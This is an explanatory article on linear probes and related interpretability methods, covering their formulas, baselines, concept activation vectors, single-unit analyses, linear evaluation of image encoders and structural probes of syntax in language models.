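# Linear probes: reading concepts from the hidden layers of neural networks, from image classifiers to language models

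## What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts a property of an input from the numbers inside a neural network. The property might be the kind of animal in a photograph, the contents of a square on a game board, or the truth of a sentence. Researchers fit the probe to an already trained network, which they leave unchanged. If the probe predicts well on inputs not used to fit it, the network's internal numbers contain information about the property that a weighted sum can extract.

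Researchers want such an instrument because the millions or billions of numbers inside a network are set by training, not by hand, and none of them is labeled. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers that take readings at many places at once. Language researchers had already used the idea. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, identifies two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors.

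### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers. The first layer takes the input as numbers and turns it into a new list of numbers, and each later layer works on what earlier layers produced. An activation is the list that a layer computes for one input. Just as a list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, a list of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but distances, angles and directions in it are calculated the same way as on paper.

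Today's language models are mostly transformers, a design in which the layers share a running total. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. Every layer reads the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. After layer k it is simply

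h = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer k.

A transformer's residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically. This is a good reason to look for concepts in directions, which may combine all the coordinates, before looking in single coordinates.

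In a transformer, the attention part of each layer copies information from one token's vector to another's. The vector at the last word of a sentence can therefore hold information about the whole sentence, and anyone who probes the model has to choose a token as well as a layer.

### The recipe

1. Choose a property and a rule for labelling it.
2. Collect inputs and label each one.
3. Run every input through the frozen network and record the activation at one layer.
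4. Fit the probe on part of the resulting pairs of activation and label.
5. Test it on the pairs left out.
6. Repeat at each layer.

The procedure is the same whatever the network does. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) applies it to a model that controls a robot. The researchers feed in each observation from a set of recorded trajectories, save the activations at all layers, and pair them with the feature they want to predict. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) fits a separate probe at every depth of the residual stream and at successive points in training, so the scores show where and when a grammatical variable becomes readable.

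If the test inputs in step 5 closely resemble the training inputs, a probe can pass by relying on that resemblance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which probes for the ways people explain one another's behaviour, guards against this in one of its datasets by leaving one type of scenario at a time out of training and testing the probe on it.

### The formulas

For a property with several classes, Alain and Bengio's probe computes

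softmax(Wh + b).

Here h is the activation, W holds one row of weights for each class, and b holds one offset for each class. Wh + b gives each class a score. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Fitting the probe means choosing W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct class. With two classes, the probe needs only one score, s = w·h + b, and the probability of one class is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

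For a quantity such as a date or a latitude, the usual choice is ridge regression. The prediction is w·h + b, and the fit minimises

Σ(y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. The experimenter sets λ, usually by trying several values on a further set of held-out examples. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the quantity that the predictions account for: 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a bad probe can fall below 0 on new data.

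The penalty matters because activation vectors are long and labelled examples are often few. A probe with more weights than training examples can generally match its training labels exactly, even if the labels were assigned at random. In one image classifier that Alain and Bengio studied, the early layers put out a few million numbers per picture, so they fitted their probes to a random subset of those numbers.

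Both fitting problems are convex. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, which means that it has no local minimum worse than the global one. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, and the scores are linear in the weights, so cross-entropy is also convex in the weights. Two laboratories with the same activations, labels and penalty will therefore get the same predictions, and a poor result reflects the activations and the data, not an unlucky search. Some penalty is still needed, because if a plane separates the training classes perfectly, unpenalised weights can grow forever and keep improving the fit. A nonlinear probe, which has a hidden layer of its own, has no such guarantee, and its result can depend on its random starting weights.

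### A worked example

Suppose a layer has just two numbers, and for some sentence they are h = (2, 1). A probe for "this sentence is about an animal" has weights w = (1.5, −1) and offset b = −1. Its score is

1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 1 = 1,

and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the probe gives the sentence a 73% chance of being about an animal.

The weights are also a list of two numbers, so they define a direction in the same space as the activation. This is the concept direction, along which the score rises fastest. A move at right angles to it doesn't change the score, however far it goes. For example, adding (1, 1.5) takes the activation to (3, 2.5), and the score is still 1.

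Subtracting w from h changes the activation to (0.5, 2), which lowers the score to −2.25 and the probability to about 0.10. The score drops by 3.25, the squared length of w (1.5² + 1²). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that adding α times a direction changes the score along that direction by α times its squared length.

So far, the result follows from the probe's arithmetic alone and is not evidence about the network. To test the network, the researcher puts the altered activation back into it and runs the remaining layers. If the model was about to continue the sentence with "barked" and now writes something that suits a sentence about furniture, the change affected its behaviour. Such a change is called an intervention. Researchers can also erase a direction by subtracting h's entire component along w (which here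 leaves a score of −1, the offset), or replace the activation with one from a different input.

Interventions need controls as much as probes do, because moving a model's activations far enough in any direction will change what it writes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, recommends using random directions as a baseline and checking whether unrelated behaviours stay the same.

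### Decodable, stored along a direction, used

A high probe score invites three different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The most modest claim about a property is that it is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations. A good score on held-out inputs is enough to show this, at least for the network, layer and data tested.

A stronger claim is that the network stores the property along a direction. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) take this to mean that each concept has a fixed vector, and the activation is the sum of those vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. The vector that stores a concept can differ from the vector that reads it. If the network stores their example concepts, "cat" and "happy", along (1, 0) and (1, 1), then a probe for "cat" needs weights at right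 angles to (1, 1) so that "happy" doesn't affect its reading. The weights (1, −1) read "cat" exactly, yet they point 45 degrees away from the direction that stores it. This matters for interventions, because subtracting (1, 0) lowers the reading for "cat" by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged, whereas subtracting the probe's weights lowers "cat" by 2 and raises "happy" by 1.

Most people want to know whether the network uses the property, meaning that later layers compute the output from it. A probe score cannot establish this, because the probe is fitted separately, without using the network's output. Belinkov describes an experiment with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy in which they trained networks on data where a linguistic property never varied, so tracking it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property.

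*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that part of what a probe read in one language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, drove the model's output, but much of it did not. The probe separated true statements from false ones. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into many separate components, and ranked the components by how closely they align with the probe and by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing components that ranked high on both flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time. Removing the same number of components that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped it 6% of the time, compared with 1% for random components.

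The linear representation hypothesis generalizes the claim about storage. Its strong form holds that networks represent all the concepts they use as directions in activation space, while its weak form holds that they represent some concepts that way. Lewis Smith drew this distinction in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), which calls the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative. Nothing can refute the weak form, because any concept that turns out not to be a direction can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues would prefer that researchers name the network, layer, concept and data each time, and state whether they mean that the concept is linearly decodable or that the network uses it. That seems right, and it makes the individual claims testable.

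### What to compare a score with

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on what the score is compared with. If 90% of the test sentences are true, a "probe" that ignores the activations and always answers "true" scores 90%. A probe therefore has to at least score higher than both random guessing and always giving the most common answer.

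Guessing can beat chance in less obvious ways. *Refit the Probe* (2026) probes networks trained on tasks that require tracking a changing state, including one based on the six orderings of three objects. Blind guessing among the six would be right 16.7% of the time, but guessing from the position in the sequence alone raises that to 17.7%. New probes fitted to labels shuffled across sequences also scored about 17.7%, while the probe fitted to the real labels on a transformer reached 93.8%.

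The untrained-network baseline is more demanding. The experimenter builds a network of the same design, leaves its weights random, and fits the same kind of probe to it. Random layers still combine the input in many new ways, and a weighted sum of their outputs can often be useful. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports an R² near 1 from random networks in a simulation once the layers were about 100 numbers wide. Only the improvement over such a baseline can be attributed to training.

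With text, the wording alone may also reveal the answer. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* fits a classifier to word frequencies in the scenarios, without using a language model, and finds that probes on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models beat it at most layers. Belinkov lists upper bounds, such as human accuracy or the accuracy of a model trained from scratch for the probing task, which show how much a probe's score could still improve.

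### Why researchers keep the probe simple

A linear probe is restricted to a weighted sum because a more powerful probe can work out the concept on its own. For example, a large enough nonlinear probe on the raw pixels of a photograph is an image classifier, and its success would only confirm that the photograph contains a dog.

A linear probe measures how easily information can be extracted from a layer of an image classifier, rather than how much information, in the strict sense, the layer contains. Alain and Bengio note that a layer can only keep or lose the information about the input that the previous layer passed on, never add to it. But the information that remains gets easier to extract with depth. By contrast, a probe of unlimited power, given enough data, would tend to do at least as well on the input as on any later layer.

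*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. On parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a nonlinear one 97.3%. Hewitt and Liang then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. The linear probe scored 71.2% and the nonlinear one 92.8%. Both memorised a good deal, but the nonlinear probe could have reached most of its original score without using any grammatical information from the network.

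Tiago Pimentel and colleagues, whose work Belinkov reviews, argue that researchers should use the most complex probe available to measure how much information a layer holds, since a weak probe gives an underestimate. They have a point about that question, so a low score from a linear probe is poor evidence that a layer lacks the information. Lee and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

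## Image classifiers: object classes and human concepts

Image classifiers are convenient to probe first because their training pictures are already labeled. The network's last layer predicts which object a picture shows, and a researcher can train a probe to make the same prediction from each earlier layer.

### A precursor with kernels

Montavon, Braun and Müller, in *Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels*, measured how hard it is to recognise a handwritten digit from the activations at each layer. They used a kernel, a formula that turns the distance between two activations into a similarity:

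k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²).

The similarity is 1 for identical activations and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. For each layer, Montavon and colleagues tabulated the similarities among 2,500 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They kept the d strongest patterns of variation in the table, fitted a linear model to classify the digits from them, and tested it on 7,500 other images. If a small d gives a low error, the network has already mostly separated the digits by that layer.

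They compared three networks. The first was a plain network in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The second had the same design, but its weights were first trained without labels. The third was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. After training on digits, with d fixed at 16, the error fell with depth in all three.

Montavon and colleagues also tested networks that had never received a digit label. With random weights, the first layers of the convolutional network made digits slightly easier to recognise, while each layer of the plain network made them harder. Training the networks to tell upright digits from rotated or flipped ones produced early layers in the convolutional network that also helped with recognising digits, but it made the plain network worse for this than random weights did. A network's design can thus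 raise or lower such a score before any training on the task, which is why an untrained network is used as a baseline.

### Why later layers do better with no more information

Alain and Bengio dropped the kernel and used the plain linear probe. Their puzzle was that probes do better at later layers, although no layer can add information. The data processing inequality makes that limit exact. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. If X is connected to Z only through Y, then

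I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Each layer of the network computes its activation from the previous layer's activation alone, so it cannot contain more information about a picture's correct label than the previous layer did. For example, if the task is to say whether a photograph of the savannah contains a lion, the label carries at most one bit of information, and no layer can contain more of that information than the pixels do.

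Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between how much information something holds and how easy it is to use with a picture of a lion and a hex dump, the same file written out as rows of digits and letters. The dump holds more information, but a person would need the picture to recognize the lion in time to react.

The last step of an image classifier is softmax(Wh + b), the same formula a linear probe uses. Training therefore strongly favors final activations that let a weighted sum separate the classes. The training objective does not require this of the middle layers, so any separability there is a by-product.

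### Three working networks and a broken one

Alain and Bengio first tested a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, putting a probe before and after nearly every operation. Before training, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the network's random layers. The biggest drop came at the first ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. After training, the error fell at every step except for a small kink at the first fully connected layer.

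The error on MNIST is already only 2% with random weights, so training can reduce it very little. But MNIST is an easy task. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder, and random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time.

ResNet-50, the first of two ImageNet classifiers in the study, has 16 blocks, each of which adds its output to its input, much as the layers of a transformer add to the residual stream. Each block puts out a set of channels, and a channel is a grid that holds one filter's response at each position in the picture. Alain and Bengio averaged every channel over its positions and fitted the probes to the averages. At the input the error was 0.99. The errors after the blocks fall into four groups, which differ in the number of channels:

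| Blocks | Channels | Error after the group's first block | Error after its last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The larger inputs to the later probes can't explain most of the fall in error. The error drops within each group, by 26 points in the third, even though the number of channels stays the same. It rises by a point where the number of channels doubles from 512 to 1,024.

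Averaging is a more serious concern, since it discards where things are in the picture. This probably hurts early layers most, because edges mean little without their arrangement, while a strong response to dog faces means much the same wherever the face appears. If Alain and Bengio also averaged the input, the probe on it received only the mean red, green and blue values of each photograph, so an error of 0.99 would be expected. Some of the difference in error between the top and bottom of the table may therefore come from how they shortened the activations.

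For Inception v3, the other ImageNet classifier, Alain and Bengio instead gave each probe a random subset of 1,000 numbers from its layer. This favours layers with few numbers, and they admit that they found no simple fair solution. The error still fell almost smoothly with depth. Inception v3 also has a side branch with its own classifier, used only to help training. Probes taken during training showed that this branch was ahead of the main one early on, as suspected, but only slightly.

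They then built a network that they expected to fail. It had 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each, far too many for MNIST, and it would not normally train. It did train when they added a connection that carried the input past the first half of the layers, and the final error looked normal. The probes, however, showed that the shortcut had left the first 64 layers carrying no useful signal, although their weights were not zero. This is a good use of a probe because the conclusion requires no theory of how networks represent things, only the observation that the labels can't be read where they should be.

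The steady fall in probe error in the working networks shows that, in a few convolutional networks, the classes become easier to separate at almost every step, even though the training objective applies only at the end. Alain and Bengio found this surprising and left the explanation open. They probed for the same classes that the networks had learned to output, so the result may not extend to other properties. A property irrelevant to the task might even become harder to read in deeper layers.

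The fall also does not show that later layers use the information the probes read. A probe on the output of block 13 of ResNet-50 classifies 49% of the pictures correctly, but block 14 may respond to quite different directions in that output.

### Testing whether a network relies on stripes

Alain and Bengio pointed out that a probe's labels need not be the network's own classes. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues applied this idea to concepts that people choose, such as "striped", and added a test of whether the concept affects the network's output. They call the method Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV.

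The user defines a concept with examples. To study stripes, the user collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points to the striped side. It is the concept direction of an ordinary linear probe, scaled to length 1. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from an image search.

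The next step brings in the class. Take a photograph x of a zebra, with activation h at the chosen layer, and let g(h) be the score that the remaining layers give to "zebra" before the softmax. The directional derivative along the CAV v is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [g(h + εv) − g(h)] / ε = ∇g(h) · v.

The directional derivative measures how fast the zebra score g(h) rises as the activation h moves a tiny distance in the striped direction. The gradient ∇g(h) lists how fast the score rises with each number in h.

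Suppose the layer has two numbers and v = (0.8, 0.6). For one zebra photograph, the gradient is (0.4, −0.2), so S = 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.20, and a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. For another, the gradient is (−0.3, 0.1), so S = −0.24 + 0.06 = −0.18, and the same step lowers the score.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. A score near 1 means that stripes push the network towards "zebra" in almost every photograph, a score near 0 means that they push it away, and 0.5 means that they have no consistent effect. Because the score uses only the sign of S, a concept with a weak but consistent influence can score as high as one that dominates the decision.

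Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, yields a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore fit each concept's CAV many times, typically 500, against different batches of random photographs, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. They use a stricter significance threshold to correct for multiple comparisons. In one layer of the classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" had appeared important for zebras, but that result failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important.

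TCAV gives better evidence than a probe score of whether the network uses a concept, because its derivative is computed through the network's own later layers. The derivative measures the response to an infinitesimal intervention on the activations. That intervention is artificial, however, and real photographs may never move the activations in exactly that direction.

### What the method found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception v3. Several results were reassuring, such as the importance of red for fire engines and of Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Others exposed biases in the training pictures. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a racial concept was highly relevant to "ping-pong ball". "Arms" was the most important of the concepts they tried for "dumbbell", which fits an earlier observation that images generated to activate the dumbbell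 unit included an arm holding the weight.

The CAV classifiers also served as ordinary probes. Their accuracy on held-out pictures was high at every layer for colours, but rose with depth for objects and people. The steady improvement with depth that the ResNet-50 table shows for object classes therefore doesn't extend to everything a picture contains.

Nobody knows what a normal classifier relies on, so Kim and colleagues also built a case where they could find out. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on versions of this collection in which the captions were wrong at different rates. They tested each network on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. By this measure, all four networks recognised cabs mainly from the image, but some relied on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely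 matched these results. When 50 people looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an output, they picked the more important concept (image or caption) only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

The medical application concerned diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The network graded photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe). At grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use for that grade and a low score to an irrelevant one. At grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. Consistent with this, the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

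Findings like this make the method attractive because a specialist can act on them without knowing anything about activations. But this finding comes from one network and one specialist, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether correcting the network removed the errors.

### The choice of pictures

A CAV depends on the pictures behind it, and the random ones cause two different problems.

One problem is sampling noise: a new batch of random photographs gives a slightly different boundary and so a different CAV. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They confirmed this on images, text, tables and combined image-and-text models.

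The TCAV score may not stabilize as the CAV does. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the score's variance levelled off while the CAV kept getting steadier. They attribute this to the way the score counts signs. If S is almost zero for some zebra photographs, a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign. A practitioner might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters. Averaging over s separate runs reduces the variance in proportion to 1/s. Splitting 2,000 random photographs over many runs therefore gives a more stable TCAV score, while using them all in one run gives a more stable CAV.

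The other problem is that the comparison pictures help to define the concept. A "striped" direction fitted against random photographs may partly separate textures from scenes, whereas one fitted against dotted and meshed textures has to pick out what is particular to stripes. Kim and colleagues compared related concepts in this way in many of their experiments. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found that changing the comparison pictures for a skin-cancer classifier could substantially change what a CAV meant. They also showed that a CAV can mix related concepts and can depend on position, representing "stripes on the left" if that is where the stripes are in the example pictures. They advise fitting CAVs at several layers and checking how related concepts overlap before interpreting a score.

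The concept pictures matter at least as much, and the significance test cannot detect a problem with them because they stay the same in every run. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues fitted CAVs for 32 concepts in one scene classifier, once with each of two labelled collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The CAVs recognised their concepts reasonably well in both, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For "rock", the similarity was slightly negative. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ too much in content. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

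That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a concept has a single direction. Two nearly perpendicular directions can both separate rocks from non-rocks, because in a large space many different weighted sums can separate any one collection of images. A direction can therefore be highly accurate and still depend heavily on the collection used to find it.

Even with perfect pictures, the vector that best reads a concept can be the wrong one for a sensitivity test. The network in the earlier example stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), and the weights (1, −1) read "cat" exactly. If a class score depends only on "happy", and so equals the second number of the activation, its gradient is (0, 1). The derivative along the storage direction for "cat" is 0, which is correct because cats make no difference to this class. The derivative along the reading weights is −1 for every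 picture, so the TCAV score is 0, the strongest possible sign that cats count against the class.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports the same kind of failure in experiments, where TCAV gave arbitrary scores for a concept to which the model was insensitive. It proposes finding the direction that best tracks how strongly the concept is present, instead of the one that best separates examples. Another option is to take the difference between the average activations of the two sets, which Wenkmann and Garreau found the most stable for a given amount of computing. This difference gives the storage direction only if the two sets are alike in everything but the concept.

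### Single units or combinations

A CAV can combine every number in a layer, but other researchers looked for concepts in single units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced Broden, a collection of pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Many of the labels mark the exact pixels a concept occupies.

For each unit (here, one convolutional filter) they found the level that its response exceeds only 0.5% of the time. They marked the regions of each picture where the response was above that level and compared them with the regions labelled for each concept. The measure is intersection over union (IoU):

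IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them,

with both areas summed over the whole collection. If a unit marks 100 pixels and a concept covers 150, with 50 in common, the IoU is 50/200, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04. That is a lenient bar, although they report that the ranking of networks stayed the same at other thresholds. In AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, colour and texture detectors dominated the first layers and more object and part detectors appeared in the last convolutional layer.

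In its most informative experiment, Network Dissection took the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and rotated their activation space at random, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation lost no information, because a network that first undoes it gives exactly the same outputs. A linear probe would score the same before and after, since rotating its weights to match gives the same weighted sum. Network Dissection therefore measures whether concepts line up with the network's own units, which a linear probe's score does not reflect.

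In this network, they did so much more often than expected by chance. Unlike the coordinates of a residual stream, individual units in AlexNet have a special role that mixtures of them lack, because the network applies a ReLU to each unit separately.

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tested whether the best single filter is enough to represent a concept. A layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts to represent, so they reasoned that at least some concepts must share filters. For each Broden concept, they learned one weight per filter and compared the weighted combination with the best filter alone. They did this for two tasks. The first was to decide whether an image contains the concept, which amounts to a linear probe on averaged channels. The second was to mark the concept's pixels, using a weighted combination of thresholded filter responses.

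At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the weighted combination of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 88.1% of concepts when classifying pictures and for 75.7% when marking pixels. At the first layer, the figures were 87.8% and 91.6%. A single filter is a combination in which all other weights are zero, so the combination can do worse only if its weights are fitted poorly. Most of the exceptions are therefore not evidence that a single filter encodes a concept. Of the 133 concepts where the combination did worse at classification in the last layer, 103 had at most 20 positive training pictures.

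The number of filters needed varied by concept. For classification, accuracy stopped improving by about 50 filters for most kinds of concept, but it was near its best with about 15 for scenes. For marking pixels, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The same filter could also serve several concepts. For example, one that responded to the torsos of farm animals helped to find sheep, horses and cows.

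Fong and Vedaldi treated the weights for each concept as a vector, then added and subtracted these vectors. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was closest to "sky", though the match was weak, with a cosine similarity of 0.17.

The findings of the two studies are more compatible than their premises suggest. Some units correspond to human concepts, while random mixtures of units usually don't. For most concepts, though, a weighted sum of several units gives a more complete reading than the best single unit. Like CAVs, labels for single units also depend on the pictures used to produce them. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units of their scene classifier once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, and 60 received very different labels. One was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

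### Ranking image encoders

In computer vision, linear probes are most widely used to evaluate whole networks. A self-supervised image encoder learns from pictures without labels, for instance by predicting one part or view of a picture from another. Because it doesn't output classes, its classification accuracy can't be measured directly. Researchers usually turn to linear evaluation, in which they freeze the encoder, fit a linear classifier to its final activations with ImageNet's labels, and report the classifier's accuracy. Montavon and colleagues had earlier applied the same idea when they trained networks to spot rotated digits and then measured how well the layers supported recognising the digits.

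*DINOv3* (2025) describes an encoder from Meta with 7 billion parameters that learned from images alone. A linear probe on its summary vector of each picture classifies 88.4% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly, up from 87.3% for its predecessor, DINOv2. SigLIP 2 and PEcore, two leading encoders trained on images with accompanying text, score 89.1% and 89.3%. The researchers used the same validation pictures to choose the probe's settings, which may inflate the scores a little. On a separate set of test pictures for the same classes, DINOv3 scores 81.4%, and SigLIP 2 and PEcore both score 81.6%.

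The best encoders now differ so little in ImageNet accuracy that harder pictures separate them better. On ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, the same kind of probe scores 79.0% with DINOv3 and 66.4% with DINOv2.

Training linear probes has become routine enough that researchers do it as a preliminary step. *CanViT* (2026), a project on vision models that take in a scene by glimpses, trained ImageNet probes for five smaller DINOv3 models because Meta had released one only for the largest. It computed all the activations once and saved them to disk before fitting the probes. Alain and Bengio had recommended this shortcut for ResNet-50, where they could run about 100 pictures a second through the network but read saved activations for 6,000 a second from disk.

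The ranking depends heavily on what the probe predicts. The DINOv3 researchers also fitted linear probes to predict which of 150 categories each small patch of a picture belongs to, using that patch's activation. DINOv3 reached an average IoU of 55.9 percent and DINOv2 reached 49.5, while SigLIP 2 and PEcore, which had narrowly led on ImageNet, reached 42.7 and 38.9. DINOv3 also had the lowest error when the probes predicted how far away each part of a scene was. An encoder can evidently make a picture's main object easy to read but the scene's layout hard to read, and a single accuracy figure does not show this difference.

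A linear probe's score also understates what a stronger decoder could extract from the same encoder. When the researchers replaced the probe with a decoder of 927 million trainable parameters, keeping the encoder frozen and adding training data, the score for labelling the parts of a scene rose from 55.9 to 63.0, matching the best existing system. In a video test, they used a small four-layer transformer as the probe, and the differences between encoders were less visible. They attribute this to the extra layers, which can make up for some of an encoder's weaknesses.

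## Grammar in early language models, and the problem of probes that learn the task

Linguists have labeled the parts of speech and grammatical relations in large collections of sentences, and these labels serve the same purpose for text as ImageNet's do for pictures. But interest in directions began with single words.

### Arithmetic with word vectors

Early word embeddings gave each word one vector, whatever sentence it appeared in. *A Survey of Neural Network Techniques for Feature Extraction from Text* (2017) describes how Tomas Mikolov and colleagues examined the vectors inside a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time. They found that a relation between words often corresponded to a fixed offset between vectors. The best-known example appears in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013): take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman",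 and the nearest word is "queen". In other words,

queen ≈ king + v, where v = woman − man.

The same v should then turn "uncle" into "aunt". To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", a program computes b − a + c and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result.

Lee and colleagues conclude that whether such regularities appear depends on the embedding, the test and the relation. They note that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75% on one analogy test but under 30% on BATS, a larger one.

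Even similar offsets may be weaker evidence than they seem. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, the offset from France to London will resemble the offset from China to Ottawa, although both pairs are wrong. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) measured this effect separately from the consistency of correct pairs, such as France with Paris and China with Beijing. They judged the standard test flawed, but still found real regularities in several popular embeddings.

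### Parse trees as distances

A fixed vector for "run" can't reflect that the word is a noun in "a morning run" and a verb in "they run". ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, compute a separate activation for each word in its context. ELMo passes the sentence through recurrent layers in both directions, while BERT is a transformer trained to fill in hidden words. Probes on both models predicted parts of speech very well, but parts of speech describe single words, and much of grammar consists of links between words.

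A dependency parse draws these links as a tree. John Hewitt's essay *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food." In the tree, "chef" is one step from "was", because the chef is the one who was out of food. "Store" is four steps from "was", even though the two words are right next to each other in the sentence.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between activations match distances in the tree. Their structural probe multiplies every activation by one matrix B, the same for all sentences, and takes the squared distance between the results:

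d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

To fit B, they minimised

Σ (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ |T(i, j) − d(i, j)|,

where T(i, j) is the number of steps between words i and j in the tree, n is the length of the sentence, and the outer sum runs over all sentences. Activations contain much besides grammar, and B can discard the rest.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, and there is a geometrical reason to expect this. If three words are each attached to a central word, each is one step from the centre and two steps from the other two. Ordinary distances can't match these numbers, because every pair would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the centre, which three points can't do. Squared distances match them if the three links are at right angles, since Pythagoras's theorem then gives 1 + 1 = 2 for each pair.

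Hewitt and Manning turned the distances back into a tree by joining the words of each test sentence with the set of links that had the smallest total distance. They then counted how many of the true links the tree recovered, ignoring direction.

| Activations | True links recovered |
|---|---|
| None (each word joined to the next) | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word embeddings, without context | 26.8% |
| Untrained recurrent layer on those embeddings | 59.8% |
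| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained layer is the right comparison for ELMo, so training accounts for about 17 points. The table has no equivalent baseline for BERT.

A second probe used ‖Bh‖² to predict each word's depth, which is its number of steps from the root of the tree. It identified the root in 90.1% of sentences with BERT-large and 64.4% with the untrained layer. Depth also shows the direction of a link, since the deeper word depends on the shallower one. The trees occupied a small part of the space. BERT-large's activations have 1,024 numbers, but giving B more than 64 or 128 rows did not improve the results. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses the same probe, with 64 rows, on large language models.

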